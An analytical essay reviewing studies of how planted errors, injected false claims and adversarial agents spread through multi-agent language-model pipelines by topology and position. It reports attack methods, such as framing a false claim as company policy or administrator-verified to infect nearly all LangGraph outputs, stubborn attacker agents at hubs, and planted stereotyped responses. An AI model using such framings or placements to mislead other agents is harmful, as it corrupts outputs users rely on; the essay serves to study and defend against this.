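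The model assumes that a supervisor accepts a worker's claims as readily as a worker accepts the supervisor's. This is doubtful because a supervisor's messages usually arrive as instructions and a worker's as reports. Suppose workers always accept the supervisor's claims, but the supervisor accepts a worker's claim only one time in ten. An error at the supervisor would then infect every agent, while an error at a worker would infect the other agents in only 10% of runs. This difference in acceptance rates could produce the LangGraph result by itself.

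### How much of the gap comes from filtering?

The published rates cannot establish that the supervisors filtered so strongly, because a worker's error can fail to spread in at least two other ways. The worker may leave the notice out of its output. A reviewer, for example, may have little reason to mention a data source. The worker may also never run, because the LangGraph supervisor calls workers one at a time and may not call them all.

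The low rates suggest that these explanations matter. If the rates are final coverage across all four agents, a worker that always adopted and kept its planted notice would produce 25% coverage even if no other agent adopted it. CrewAI's 15.9% would mean an average of 0.64 infected agents per run, and LangGraph's 9.7% would mean 0.39. At least 36% of the CrewAI runs and 61% of the LangGraph runs would then have ended with no infected agent, not even the worker with the notice in its instructions, so the supervisor may have had nothing to filter in those runs.

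The rates may instead leave out the planted agent, or count only runs in which the error spread through the system. In either case, 15.9% and 9.7% are each the chance that the worker ran, repeated the notice and convinced the supervisor. Xie and colleagues logged each agent's state at every step, so they could use their records to separate these three conditions.

They interpret the LangGraph result as confirmation that the supervisor is a "strict informational cut-set", a node that every message between workers must pass through. The hub of any star network fits that description, even if it forwards everything. This position lets the supervisor block an error, but whether it does depends on how it handles the message.

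The same paper contains evidence that a false claim's effect depends heavily on its wording. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into the agents' messages at a fixed point in each framework and measured how often the final output was infected. They ran each combination of framework, task set and wording 60 times. In LangGraph, a claim inserted without any framing infected the final output in at most 12% of runs. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, the rate was 100% on all three task sets. When the attacker presented it as an urgent security fix, the rate was 98% to 100%.

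CrewAI was more resistant to the same framings, with 32% to 52% of final outputs infected. Both systems use a star topology, so topology cannot explain the difference. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the frameworks' rules for coordination and routing. LangGraph had a lower infection rate than CrewAI when the notice started at a worker, but a higher one under these attacks. A low rate for one kind of planted error is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor will stop other kinds.

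### Attackers in a discussion without a manager

In Xie and colleagues' systems, moving the error from the supervisor to a worker changed both the position and the job of the faulty agent. Abedini and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. Their agents all answered the same multiple-choice question using the same basic prompt, and the hub differed only in that it exchanged messages with every other agent.

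Each group had six agents, one of them an attacker. The attacker received a random wrong answer to treat as its own belief, with instructions to keep defending it and rebut the others. The honest agents first answered alone and then discussed the question for ten rounds. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when the attacker was a worker, averaged over six language models, two question sets and four personality settings for the honest agents. The order was the same across the model families.

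An attacker in the fully connected group can also address all five honest agents directly, but it succeeds only half as often as an attacker at the hub. This fits the opinion model, in which much of the hub attacker's advantage comes from the workers reading only the hub's messages.

#### Attack success and opinion share

These percentages are attack success rates, not the opinion shares that the theory predicts, although both put the hub first. Abedini and colleagues calculate the rate using only the questions that all the honest agents answer correctly in the last round when no attacker is present. For those questions, they count the honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, and divide by the total number of honest agents. Because the rate excludes questions on which the group fails without an attacker, it does not measure the loss of accuracy over a whole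 workload.

The opinion share is the attacker's weight in the group's average belief, which includes the attacker's own belief. Suppose an honest agent starts with no belief in the false answer and ends up giving it a probability of 0.45, with 0.55 for the right answer. The attacker has gained substantial influence, but the attack success rate does not change because the agent still gives the right answer. If the false answer's probability then rises to 0.55, the agent's belief has moved only a little further, but the agent now counts as a complete success for the attacker.

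The opinion model can also predict when agents change their answers. The table shows how large the peer pull (the weight of neighbours' beliefs relative to an agent's own starting belief) must be for an honest agent to switch to the false answer. These values assume that honest agents start out certain of the right answer, that readers with five sources give each source equal attention, and that an agent switches once it gives the false answer a probability above 0.5.

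| Attacker's position | Peer pull needed to change honest agents' answers | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.50 | 65% |
| Fully connected | 0.83 | 33% |
| Worker | 0.90 for the hub, 0.91 for the other workers | 24% |

If every agent had the same peer pull, an attack from a given position would always succeed or always fail. The intermediate rates suggest that agents are easier to sway on some questions than on others, and that some models are easier to sway in general. The rates would fit a peer pull above 0.5 in about two thirds of cases, above 0.83 in a third and above 0.9 in a quarter. This is only a rough check, because a persuasive attacker may get more than an equal share of its readers' attention.

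The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the position. In tests with a very stubborn and persuasive attacker, the attacker's average success rate across the three positions was 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49% for Ministral-3-14B, a fivefold difference. Moving the attacker from a worker position to the hub multiplied its success by 2.7. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made attacks less successful, but it helped least against an attacker at the hub, as the theory predicts.

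### Where should the one good agent sit?

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question through Byzantine fault tolerance, the study in computer science of how a network can agree when some members behave arbitrarily or lie. A classical result is that ordinary computers can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third are faulty. Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven language-model agents and mainly reported the extreme case in which six were faulty.

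The "malicious" agents were weaker models with no instruction to deceive. GPT-3.5-turbo played the faulty agents and GPT-4o-mini played the good one. The researchers chose ten questions per task that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. The results therefore concern how correct and incorrect answers spread, and are not evidence that LLM groups can beat the classical limit against real attackers.

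In a random graph, Zheng and colleagues put faulty agents at the nodes with the highest betweenness, closeness or degree in some runs and at the least central nodes in others. In trees, they compare faulty agents at the root, in the middle and at the leaves. They state that the groups remained robust when faulty agents occupied critical positions, but they report results by placement only for the star network.

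With six of the seven agents faulty, even the star comparison differs from the usual one, because it shows how much the one strong agent helps in each position. When the hub is faulty, so are five of the six workers, and the strong agent is the remaining worker. When only workers are faulty, the strong agent is the hub.

The experiments used three methods for reaching agreement. In plain discussion, agents read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. In the second method, agents also stated their confidence, and more confident answers counted for more. The third estimated confidence from the internal activity of Llama models. Most of the safety questions in the table sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and a good agent answers them.

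| Method and task | Agents correct at the end, strong hub | Agents correct at the end, strong worker | Group answers correct out of ten, strong hub | Group answers correct out of ten, strong worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discussion, mathematics | 87% | 74% | 9 | 8 |
| Plain discussion, safety | 94% | 34% | 9 | 1 |
| Stated confidence, mathematics | 100% | 69% | 10 | 9 |
| Stated confidence, safety | 43% | 4% | 3 | 2 |
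| Stated confidence, commonsense | 77% | 49% | 5 | 7 |
| Internal confidence, all three tasks | 100% | 29% | 10 | 10 |

In every row, more agents ended up correct when the strong agent was at the hub. Under plain discussion, this advantage was much larger in the safety task than in mathematics, where the weak models got many questions right on their own. In the plain mathematics runs, 64% to 71% of first answers were correct, although only one agent in seven was a strong model.

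The advantage is less consistent for the group's answer. In the commonsense task, the group answered seven of ten questions correctly with the strong agent at a worker position and five with it at the hub. That difference could easily be chance, but the row shows that correcting more agents does not guarantee a better final output.

The last row follows almost entirely from the rules of the method. The researchers chose questions that the strong Llama model answered correctly and the weaker one did not, so exactly one of the seven agents started out right. In a single round, each agent then adopted the answer of a more confident neighbour. A hub that started out right could therefore correct all six workers, while a worker that started out right could correct only the hub, leaving two of the seven agents right, or 29%. The other graphs fit the same count; in the chain, three agents ended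 up right, as they would if the strong agent had two neighbours. The group's answer was correct in both stars because the method picked the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents held it.

A hub thus spreads corrections as efficiently as errors. If a developer can afford only one strong model and wants as many agents as possible to reach the right answer, the hub of a star is a good place for it.

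### Hubs in a population of 10,000

In a star network, workers receive information only from the single hub. Larger networks usually have many moderately busy agents, and most agents receive messages from several others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied how much placement matters in such networks. They simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents and used 10,000 in the placement tests.

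The agents played the naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on a convention. Two linked agents meet, and each chooses one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". If they choose the same word, both gain points. Otherwise, both lose points. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and uses them to choose its next word. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, but one word usually takes over.

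Passaro and colleagues ran their simulations from tables of probabilities, because calling a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive. The tables came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which presented four models with every possible memory and recorded how likely each model was to choose each word.

Passaro and colleagues tested how easily an established word could be overturned by replacing some agents with committed ones that always used the other word. The remaining agents started with memories full of successful meetings that used the established word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the established word in at least half of the runs. They measured it with committed agents at the nodes with the most links, at random nodes and at the nodes with the fewest links.

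In the more uneven of the two networks, half of the agents had four or five links and the most connected had up to 100. The median critical mass of committed agents there was 2.6% when they were placed at hubs, 16.0% at random nodes and 34.9% at low-degree nodes. In the more even network, where few agents had many more links than the rest, the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. In every combination of model, word pair and direction of change, hub placement needed no more committed agents than random placement, and random placement needed no more than low-degree placement.

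#### A hub's advantage is mostly its number of links

The simulation picks a random link for each meeting, so an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many meetings as an agent with five. A fair comparison between placements therefore has to count links as well as agents. Every link has two ends, and the share of these ends that belong to committed agents is roughly the chance that an ordinary agent's next partner is committed. This share can be calculated at each median from the uneven network's degree statistics.

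| Placement of committed agents | Median critical mass | Average links per committed agent | Share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 54 | 16% |
| Random nodes | 16.0% | 8.6 | 16% |
| Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | about 4.1 | 17% |

The differences between placements almost disappear, and the convention falls once about one meeting in six is with a committed agent. In the more even network, the figure is about 13% for all three placements. The calculation compares medians over many models and word pairs, so individual cases may differ, but it suggests that a hub is dangerous in this game mainly because it talks to more agents. If so, degree alone predicts the danger well, and more elaborate measures of centrality would add little.

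A control experiment supports this. Hubs reached a high rate of successful meetings slightly earlier than other agents. When Passaro and colleagues redrew all the links before every meeting, while keeping each agent's number of links the same, the hubs' lead at a success rate of 80% barely changed. They conclude that the lead at that stage comes only from hubs having more meetings.

This mechanism differs from the one in Abedini and colleagues' star networks, where the attacker at the hub had no more direct contacts than the attacker in the fully connected group. The hub attacker's advantage came from the workers being isolated from one another. In Passaro and colleagues' networks, every agent has at least four neighbours, so a single hub can't isolate any of them.

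#### Limits of the simulation

The critical mass depends strongly on the model and the word. With random placement on the uneven network, its median was 0.1% when committed agents pushed Llama's population towards the word it tended to favour, and 37% when they pushed QwQ's population away from its favoured word. In two word pairs, Llama's population abandoned the established word without any committed agents.

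The four models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They differ so much from one another that the 3%, 16% and 35% are a poor guide to the numbers for current models. The order of the placements is more likely to apply to current models because it held for all four.

The game also differs from an agent pipeline. Neither word is the correct answer, so an agent cannot defend the established one by checking evidence. Agents meet for up to 100,000 rounds, whereas a pipeline normally finishes after a few handoffs. No agent in the game writes a final output, and the critical mass measures how easily a persistent minority changes a shared habit, which is closer to coverage than to final-output failure.

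### How uneven are real agent networks?

The advantage of attacking hubs grows with the inequality of the network, so it matters how unequal real networks are. One example is Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed its first twelve days, during which 15,083 active accounts produced 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments.

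The Moltbook network links each commenter to the author of the post. It had 14,067 accounts, and the average account was linked to about 15 others. The busiest commenter had commented on posts by 3,473 accounts, roughly 225 times that average. In Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, the limit of 100 links was about 12 times the average. If the number of links matters on Moltbook as it does in the naming game, an attacker who controlled the busiest accounts would need an even smaller share of the population.

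Some accounts in the comment network are central because they comment on many posts, and others because they attract comments from many accounts. The most commented-on author received comments from 423 others. Price and colleagues ranked accounts separately for each role, and the two top-20 lists shared no accounts. Only about 1% of links ran in both directions. A prolific commenter can place text on thousands of other accounts' posts, while a popular author can place it in one post that many accounts open. Counting all of an account's links together works well when every link runs both ways, but here it would mix up these two ways of spreading an injection.

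Attention was even more concentrated than commenting, with the top 1% of accounts receiving 97% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and 1 when one account has everything, was 0.99 for upvotes and 0.60 for the number of posts. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter averaged 1.9, although the early accounts had more time to collect them.

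Some of the accounts behind these figures may not be agents, since press reports at the time pointed to weak or missing checks on who operated them. The data include at most 100 comments per post, so the most popular authors probably had more links than the study counted. Many links were also short-lived. About 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was two and a half minutes. A comment doesn't show that the post's author read it, and Price and colleagues did not trace whether any claim passed from one account to another.

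## In a chain of agents, is an early error worse than a late one?

As the bus example showed, an early error in a chain can reach more agents than a late one, but more agents can also correct it. To put numbers on this trade-off, suppose each later stage corrects the error with probability c, independently of the other stages. An error that starts at stage i of n reaches the output only if all n − i later stages miss it, so it survives with probability

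(1 − c)^(n − i).

In a chain of five agents with c = 0.2, this gives the following results.

| Stage where the error starts | Average number of agents that carry it | Probability that it reaches the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The positions again rank in opposite orders by coverage and by final output, but the ranking by final output holds only if c is above zero. If c is zero, no stage corrects errors, so every error reaches the output wherever it starts, and early errors are worse because they reach more agents.

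The correction rate may also differ between stages. An agent needs something to check a message against, and a wrong figure may be harder to recognise once other agents have built on it.

Yu and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this multiplication. For each agent in six kinds of workflow, they measured how much a change in its input altered its output, separately for four types of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevant content. To predict the effect on the final output, they multiplied these measurements along each path through the workflow and added the results together. Across three models, the predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression directly from the planted error to the final output. The predicted sizes improved much less. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from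 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Multiplying stage by stage therefore seems better suited to ranking conditions than to predicting how much harm an error will do.

### Replacing one response in a chain

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of an agent's position. Five copies of the same model each saw a person's full profile and gave a yes-or-no decision with a justification of up to 50 words. In the chain, each agent after the first also saw the response of the agent just before it. The three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years and whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 profiles, split equally by gender and by correct answer.

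The researchers compared ordinary runs with runs in which they replaced one agent's response. The replacement was always yes for men and no for women, justified by a crude stereotype, for example that women are well known not to earn that much. This method controls exactly what enters the chain, whereas an agent given a biased prompt would still produce its own wording.

The basic measure is decision divergence, the share of cases in which an agent's decision differs between the two runs. The network-level figure averages this over all the agents that respond after the replacement, while the system-level figure counts only changes in the final decision. The adoption score is the changes towards the planted decision minus the changes away from it. If an agent's usual decisions favour neither gender, half of them already match the planted ones, so even an agent that copied every time would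 diverge in only 50% of cases.

In the chain, network-level divergence generally rose as the replacement moved closer to the final decision. The rise was clearest for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

| Task | Replacement at the first agent | Replacement at the fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 19% | 40% |
| Return to hospital | 22% | 38% |
| Income (implied by the average) | about 10% | about 12% |
| Average | 17% | 30% |

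The two columns average over different agents. The figure for a replacement at the first agent covers agents two to five, while the figure for a replacement at the fourth covers only the fifth. For the fourth agent, the network-level and system-level figures are therefore the same, and 30% of final decisions changed. For the first agent, the system-level figure was probably below 17%, because divergence generally shrank from one agent to the next, especially in the Gemma models. Comparing only final decisions would be fairer, and would make the late position look even worse.

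However, the models mostly weren't adopting the planted decisions when they changed their own. On balance, Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the planted decisions in the chain, so its 30% measures how much the planted response disturbed the system. Gemma-4-12B's changes showed little tendency in either direction. Only Qwen3-8B clearly followed the stereotype. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B random decisions with reasons unrelated to gender, its decisions often changed even more but did not drift towards the stereotype.

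The Qwen3-8B results also reveal a problem with comparing positions. A replacement at the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and a replacement at the second agent changed 32% of the third's. Both receiving agents read the same profile, instruction and planted text, so they should respond in nearly the same way. Most of the difference must come from the ordinary runs, in which decisions had already shifted as they passed along the chain. This shift may also explain part of the rise towards the end of the chain. On the reoffending task, however, Qwen3-8B diverged less as the replacement moved later.

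For some models, the results provide little evidence about the effect of position. Qwen3.5-9B's decisions differed in 16% to 39% of cases between ordinary runs of the chain, and its divergence after a replacement stayed within that range.

### The cycle, the star and the two voting groups

Chataigner and colleagues' cycle adds a sixth step to the chain, in which the first agent receives the fifth agent's response, revises its original decision and gives the final one. This revision lowered the divergence of the final decision for every model and every position that the chain and the cycle share.

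The cycle also produced an exception to the rule that later replacements are worse. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the fourth agent changed 28% of final decisions, but replacing the fifth, which the first agent reads directly, changed only 14%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent can recognise a crude stereotype but not the fifth agent's paraphrase of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last agent in the plain chain also read the crude version directly and diverged much more. Unlike that agent, the first agent in the cycle had the advantage of having made its own decision before the stereotype appeared.

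The justifications support the idea that a paraphrase can hide an error. In sampled cases where Qwen3-8B changed a correct answer to match the stereotype, it often rejected gender-based reasoning but changed the answer anyway. For women, it called evidence such as education and capital gains insufficient, although it had accepted the same evidence in the ordinary run. A later agent that checked only for the stereotype would have missed these errors.

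In the star, an error in the earliest response had the largest effect on the final decision. The hub gives a first decision, four workers respond to it, and the hub then makes the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first response changed about 27% of the workers' decisions and 22% of the final ones. Replacing the responses of one, two or three workers changed almost no final decisions, even though those responses were one step closer to the output. Replacing all four changed about 13.5%. The number of routes to the output mattered more here than the distance. An error in the hub's first response can return to the hub through all four workers and also stays in the hub's own history, while a single worker's error reaches the hub alongside three sound responses.

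The other two topologies ended in a majority vote. All five agents decided independently, then revised their decisions twice, after reading the responses of all four others (fully connected) or three of them (a mesh). Divergence stayed low when the researchers replaced the responses of up to three agents. When they replaced four, it reached 12% in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh with Qwen3-8B. Voting kept some of the changed decisions from affecting the final one. After four replacements in the second round of the mesh, 10% of individual decisions changed, but only 5% of final decisions did.

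Timing mattered in these groups too. When the researchers replaced an agent's response in the second round instead of the first, the agent was generally less likely to change its next decision, except on the income task in the mesh. By the second round, the agent already had an independent decision of its own in its history, which seems to have protected it, as in the cycle.

Replaced responses also increased unfairness more in some topologies than in others. Chataigner and colleagues took cases where the correct answer was yes and measured the gap between how often the system answered yes for men and for women. For Qwen3-8B, replaced responses widened this gap by up to 0.70 in the chain, 0.61 in the cycle and 0.25 in the fully connected group. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect, especially in the chain and the cycle. Decisions could be unstable even when the gap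 barely changed. With Gemma-4-12B, a replacement at the chain's fourth agent changed up to 20% of final decisions, but the changes affected both genders alike or cancelled out.

### When later stages cannot see the problem

Chataigner and colleagues' agents could always return to the profile, but in Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipeline, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. The four stages extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. Bu and colleagues always planted the fault, a wrong step and a wrong answer, at the first stage. With this fault, the pipeline kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy with Qwen3-14B, 29% with Qwen3-8B, 23% with Phi-4 and 67% with Llama-3.1-8B.

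Without a fault, the Llama chain solved only 20% of the 120 problems, while one direct call to the same model solved 52%. The chain's accuracy had little room to fall, so the fact that Bu and colleagues detected no drop from the fault does not show that the chain is robust.

To test whether the missing problem text caused the losses, Bu and colleagues gave the text to one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the stage that received the faulty message. They kept the models, problems and fault the same. In a control, all three stages received the problem with every word replaced by a blank.

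| Model | Fault-free, no re-grounding | Fault, no re-grounding | Fault, three stages given blanks | Fault, three stages re-grounded | Fault-free, three stages re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 21% | 19% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 20% | 20% | 58% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 19% | 18% | 58% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 13% | 14% | 37% | 38% |

The blanks had no effect, so the longer prompt cannot explain the recovery. Accuracy generally rose as Bu and colleagues revealed a quarter, half or three quarters of the words. They call the underlying property re-derivability, which is how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem. An inspector agent they added also helped only when it could see the problem.

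Re-grounding tripled Phi-4's accuracy under the fault but left its fault-free accuracy unchanged, which is the clearest evidence that it repairs the fault itself. Qwen3-14B's result is harder to interpret because re-grounding raised its accuracy by 30 percentage points even without a fault. Much of its recovery under the fault may come from repairing a pipeline that was already losing information, since a single direct call solved 83% of the problems.

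Nearly all the recovery came from the first re-grounded stage. With Qwen3-14B, re-grounding that stage alone raised accuracy under the fault from 21% to 53%, and the pipeline kept 76% of its fault-free accuracy, up from 37%. This used about 60 extra tokens (word fragments) per problem, in a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding the second stage raised accuracy under the fault to 60%, but fault-free accuracy rose more, so the share kept fell to 69%. Re-grounding the third changed neither figure. The other models showed a similar pattern.

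In another version, each stage saw the outputs of all earlier stages, but this did not substitute for seeing the problem itself. When all three later stages could also read the problem, the extra history made no detectable difference on three models and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on Llama. The history includes any fault from the first stage, so later stages receive that fault too.

These experiments do not compare early errors with late ones, because the fault always started at the first stage. In a three-stage pipeline, with two stages after the fault and no re-grounding, the four models kept 4% to 23% of their fault-free accuracy, less than in the four-stage pipeline. This may be because each later stage adds a chance of correction, but the three-stage pipeline also divided the work differently.

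### Do errors become harder to recognise as they travel?

In practice, later agents calculate with an error and rewrite it, although the opening calculation assumes that it stays the same at every stage. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a researcher agent that reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst uses the figure to calculate a growth rate of 8.3%, a writer attributes the growth to supply-chain problems, and a reviewer without access to the accounts approves the report as well reasoned.

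Singh and Pawar studied this sequence with 140 questions about company filings. They changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, moving amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. GPT-4o then audited each agent's output for the errors without having the correct figures. A program with access to the reference data also checked for them by matching numbers.

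| Output | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% | 76% |

The largest drop occurred when the analyst turned reported figures into calculations, and the reviewer changed little. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors invisible, but the table can't fully separate invisible errors from absent ones. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 61% of the planted figures were still in the final report. Most of the loss happened at the writer, which had to condense the analysis into 300 to 500 words and may have left figures out. If the first pipeline also dropped figures, some of the errors that neither method found were no longer there. But a conclusion based on a wrong figure can remain after the figure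 is dropped, and searching for matching numbers would miss it.

Singh and Pawar also ran the pipeline with an automatic check at each of the three handoffs. The first check missed 25% of the errors, the second 48% and the third 89%. They multiply these "escape rates" to predict that 11% of errors will survive, which assumes that an error that escapes one check is as likely as any other to be caught by the next. But the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught only 76.9%, so 23% escaped every check, about twice the predicted share.

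The 89% also exaggerates how hard late errors were to catch. By the third check, only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the text, largely because of the earlier checks, and the third check caught 10.7% of the original total. If every error it caught was still in the text, it caught 43% of the remaining errors. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors did become harder to catch, but much less so than the escape rates suggest.

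Even a moderate decline of this kind narrows the gap between early and late errors, because the additional chances to correct an early error are less likely to succeed. Suppose the next agent corrects a new error with probability 0.2, and this probability halves at each further handoff. An error from stage 1 of 5 then reaches the output with probability 0.67, compared with 0.41 if the correction probability stayed at 0.2. An error from stage 4 reaches the output with probability 0.80 in both cases.

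#### Chains in which errors shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report the opposite trend in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on ten topics. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. The main experiment measured the models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. They split each answer into separate claims and scored the claims from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less factual support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last.

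GPT-5.3 evidently always worked first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and the score for Llama-3-70B equals the average for third agents. The better score at the end could therefore simply mean that Llama scores better on this measure. But when a single model revised repeatedly, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.37, which suggests that revision accounts for part of the improvement.

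Despite the lower score, factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.79 to 0.77. When Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 55% of the transitions as corrections or weakened errors and 7% as amplifications. Another 15% were deletions or "overcorrections", in which an agent damaged or removed a claim that had been right. An error can therefore fade because later agents say less, and correct claims can be lost in the same way.

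### A political opinion passed along three agents

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured fading in chains of three agents that judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the recall votes of 2025. Some chains combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible orders, and others used a single model throughout. Every agent received the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, mostly in favour of recall. Each agent passed on its opinion, its confidence and its reasons.

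On a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for recall), the comments shifted the first agent by 0.171, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, a drop of 54% from first to third. When all three agents read the comments, the shift at the later agents was 0.032 larger on average. The order of the models made no detectable difference, although some models were much easier to sway than others. Comments against recall produced a smaller shift, which also shrank along the chain.

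The later agents appear to have moved back towards their own reading of the evidence. Hsu and colleagues had recorded each model's opinion of each case without comments or messages. In 366 of 576 handoffs, an agent received an opinion that differed from the one it had formed alone. The agent changed the received opinion in 42% of those handoffs, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own. It corrected more when the two opinions were further apart. This correction is more gradual than in the opening calculation, where an agent either removes an error completely or passes it on unchanged.

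Most of the influence came through the written reasons. On average, the later agents' opinions differed from the opinions they formed from the evidence alone by 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 when they received only the reasons and 0.021 when they received only the ratings for opinion and confidence. The first agents' reasons had become more negative in tone, but only 5% of them repeated a claim from the comments, so a later agent that searched for those claims would usually have found none.

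### Does access to the source explain the difference?

These results suggest that early errors fade if later agents can see the source and otherwise persist. Bu and colleagues provide the strongest support because they changed only what the later stages could see. The other studies fit the pattern, but comparing them gives much weaker evidence because they differ in task, model and kind of error.

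Seeing the source helps an agent only to the extent that the source determines the answer. A profile with a person's age, education and occupation doesn't determine their income the way a mathematics problem determines its answer. Chataigner and colleagues' agents could always read the profile, but it often left room for either decision, and replacing a response at the start of the chain still changed many decisions. Even in mathematics, the fully re-grounded pipeline lost about 30% of its accuracy to the fault on the three models that the fault clearly harmed. Gong and colleagues' experiments with single handoffs also showed that agents sometimes abandon a correct answer that their own evidence supports.

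Some errors disappear even when later agents can't check the source. About 39% of the figures Singh and Pawar planted were missing from the final report, although no later agent could look them up. When Bu and colleagues planted their fault in other reasoning tasks, it barely affected those with a yes-or-no answer, because a wrong step can lead to only one wrong answer.

The source also has to be sound. Hsu and colleagues hid the biased comments from the later agents but left the official evidence in place. The 54% fall therefore shows that influence fades when agents lose the slanted material and keep the more reliable evidence, not that hiding a source is generally useful. If the source itself is wrong, giving every agent access to it spreads the error, which is why errors in the shared input reduced the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' workflows far more than errors in one agent's input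 did.

Bu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how access to a sound source would change the comparison between early and late errors. If each of the three later stages were equally likely to correct the fault, the accuracy that the pipeline kept would imply a correction rate per stage of 8% to 14% without re-grounding (excluding Llama) and about a third with re-grounding. In a chain of five agents, a 10% rate would let 66% of errors from stage 1 and 90% of those from stage 4 reach the output. At a rate of one third, the figures would be 20% and 67%. Late errors are more likely to reach the output in both cases, but an early error seriously threatens it mainly when later agents have no source to check. The real rates are not equal, because the first re-grounded stage did most of the correcting. Also, none of these studies planted the same fault at every stage both with and without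 access to the source.

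## Do agents that combine or review others' work stop errors?

An aggregator or reviewer near the end of a pipeline has the last chance to remove other agents' errors, but it can also add errors that no later agent can remove. If 30% of the drafts that reach the bus reviewer contain an error, and the reviewer fixes half of these but introduces errors into 5% of the correct drafts, the share of wrong briefings falls from 30% to 18.5%. If only 5% of the drafts contained an error, the same reviewer would raise the share to about 7%.

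### A vote, a judge and a supervisor

We can compare ways of combining outputs by having all three researchers in the bus pipeline look up the range. The correct figure is still 240 kilometres, and any researcher who gets it wrong reports 420.

| Method | One researcher reports 420 | Two researchers report 420 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Returns 240 | Returns 420 |
| Judge that sees only the notes | Probably returns 240, but a persuasive wrong note could win | Probably returns 420 |
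| Judge that also opens the data sheet | Can confirm 240 | Can still return 240 |
| Supervisor | Can ask for a second look, but may also pass 420 on to the others | Has the same options, but most of its notes now support 420 |

A judge is a single agent that reads all the notes and picks an answer. Unlike a vote, it can be right when the majority is wrong, but it can also be wrong when the majority is right. Suppose each researcher is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Let a be the probability that the judge picks the wrong figure when one note is wrong, and b the probability that it picks the right figure when two are wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, the judge beats the vote when

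(1 − p)a < pb.

If three notes each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, exactly one is wrong in 38.4% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 9.6%. The first situation is four times as common, so a judge that rescues 40% of the cases with two wrong notes must lose fewer than 10% of those with one to beat a majority vote. If each note has a 50% chance of being wrong, the two situations are equally common, and the judge only has to rescue a larger share of the second than it loses of the first. A judge is therefore more useful when its inputs are less reliable.

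The judge can also add errors of its own. At p = 0.2, the vote returns the wrong figure in 10.4% of cases. If the judge miscopied the figure 5% of the time, the overall failure rate would rise by nearly five percentage points. Ordinary code can count the votes without that risk.

If a supervisor asks all three researchers to look again whenever they disagree, and then takes a majority vote, the failure rate falls from 10.4% to about 6%. This works only if the errors are random and the researchers do not see one another's figures. A researcher with a faulty instruction will repeat its error. If all three researchers read the same wrong web page, none of the methods helps unless someone opens a better source.

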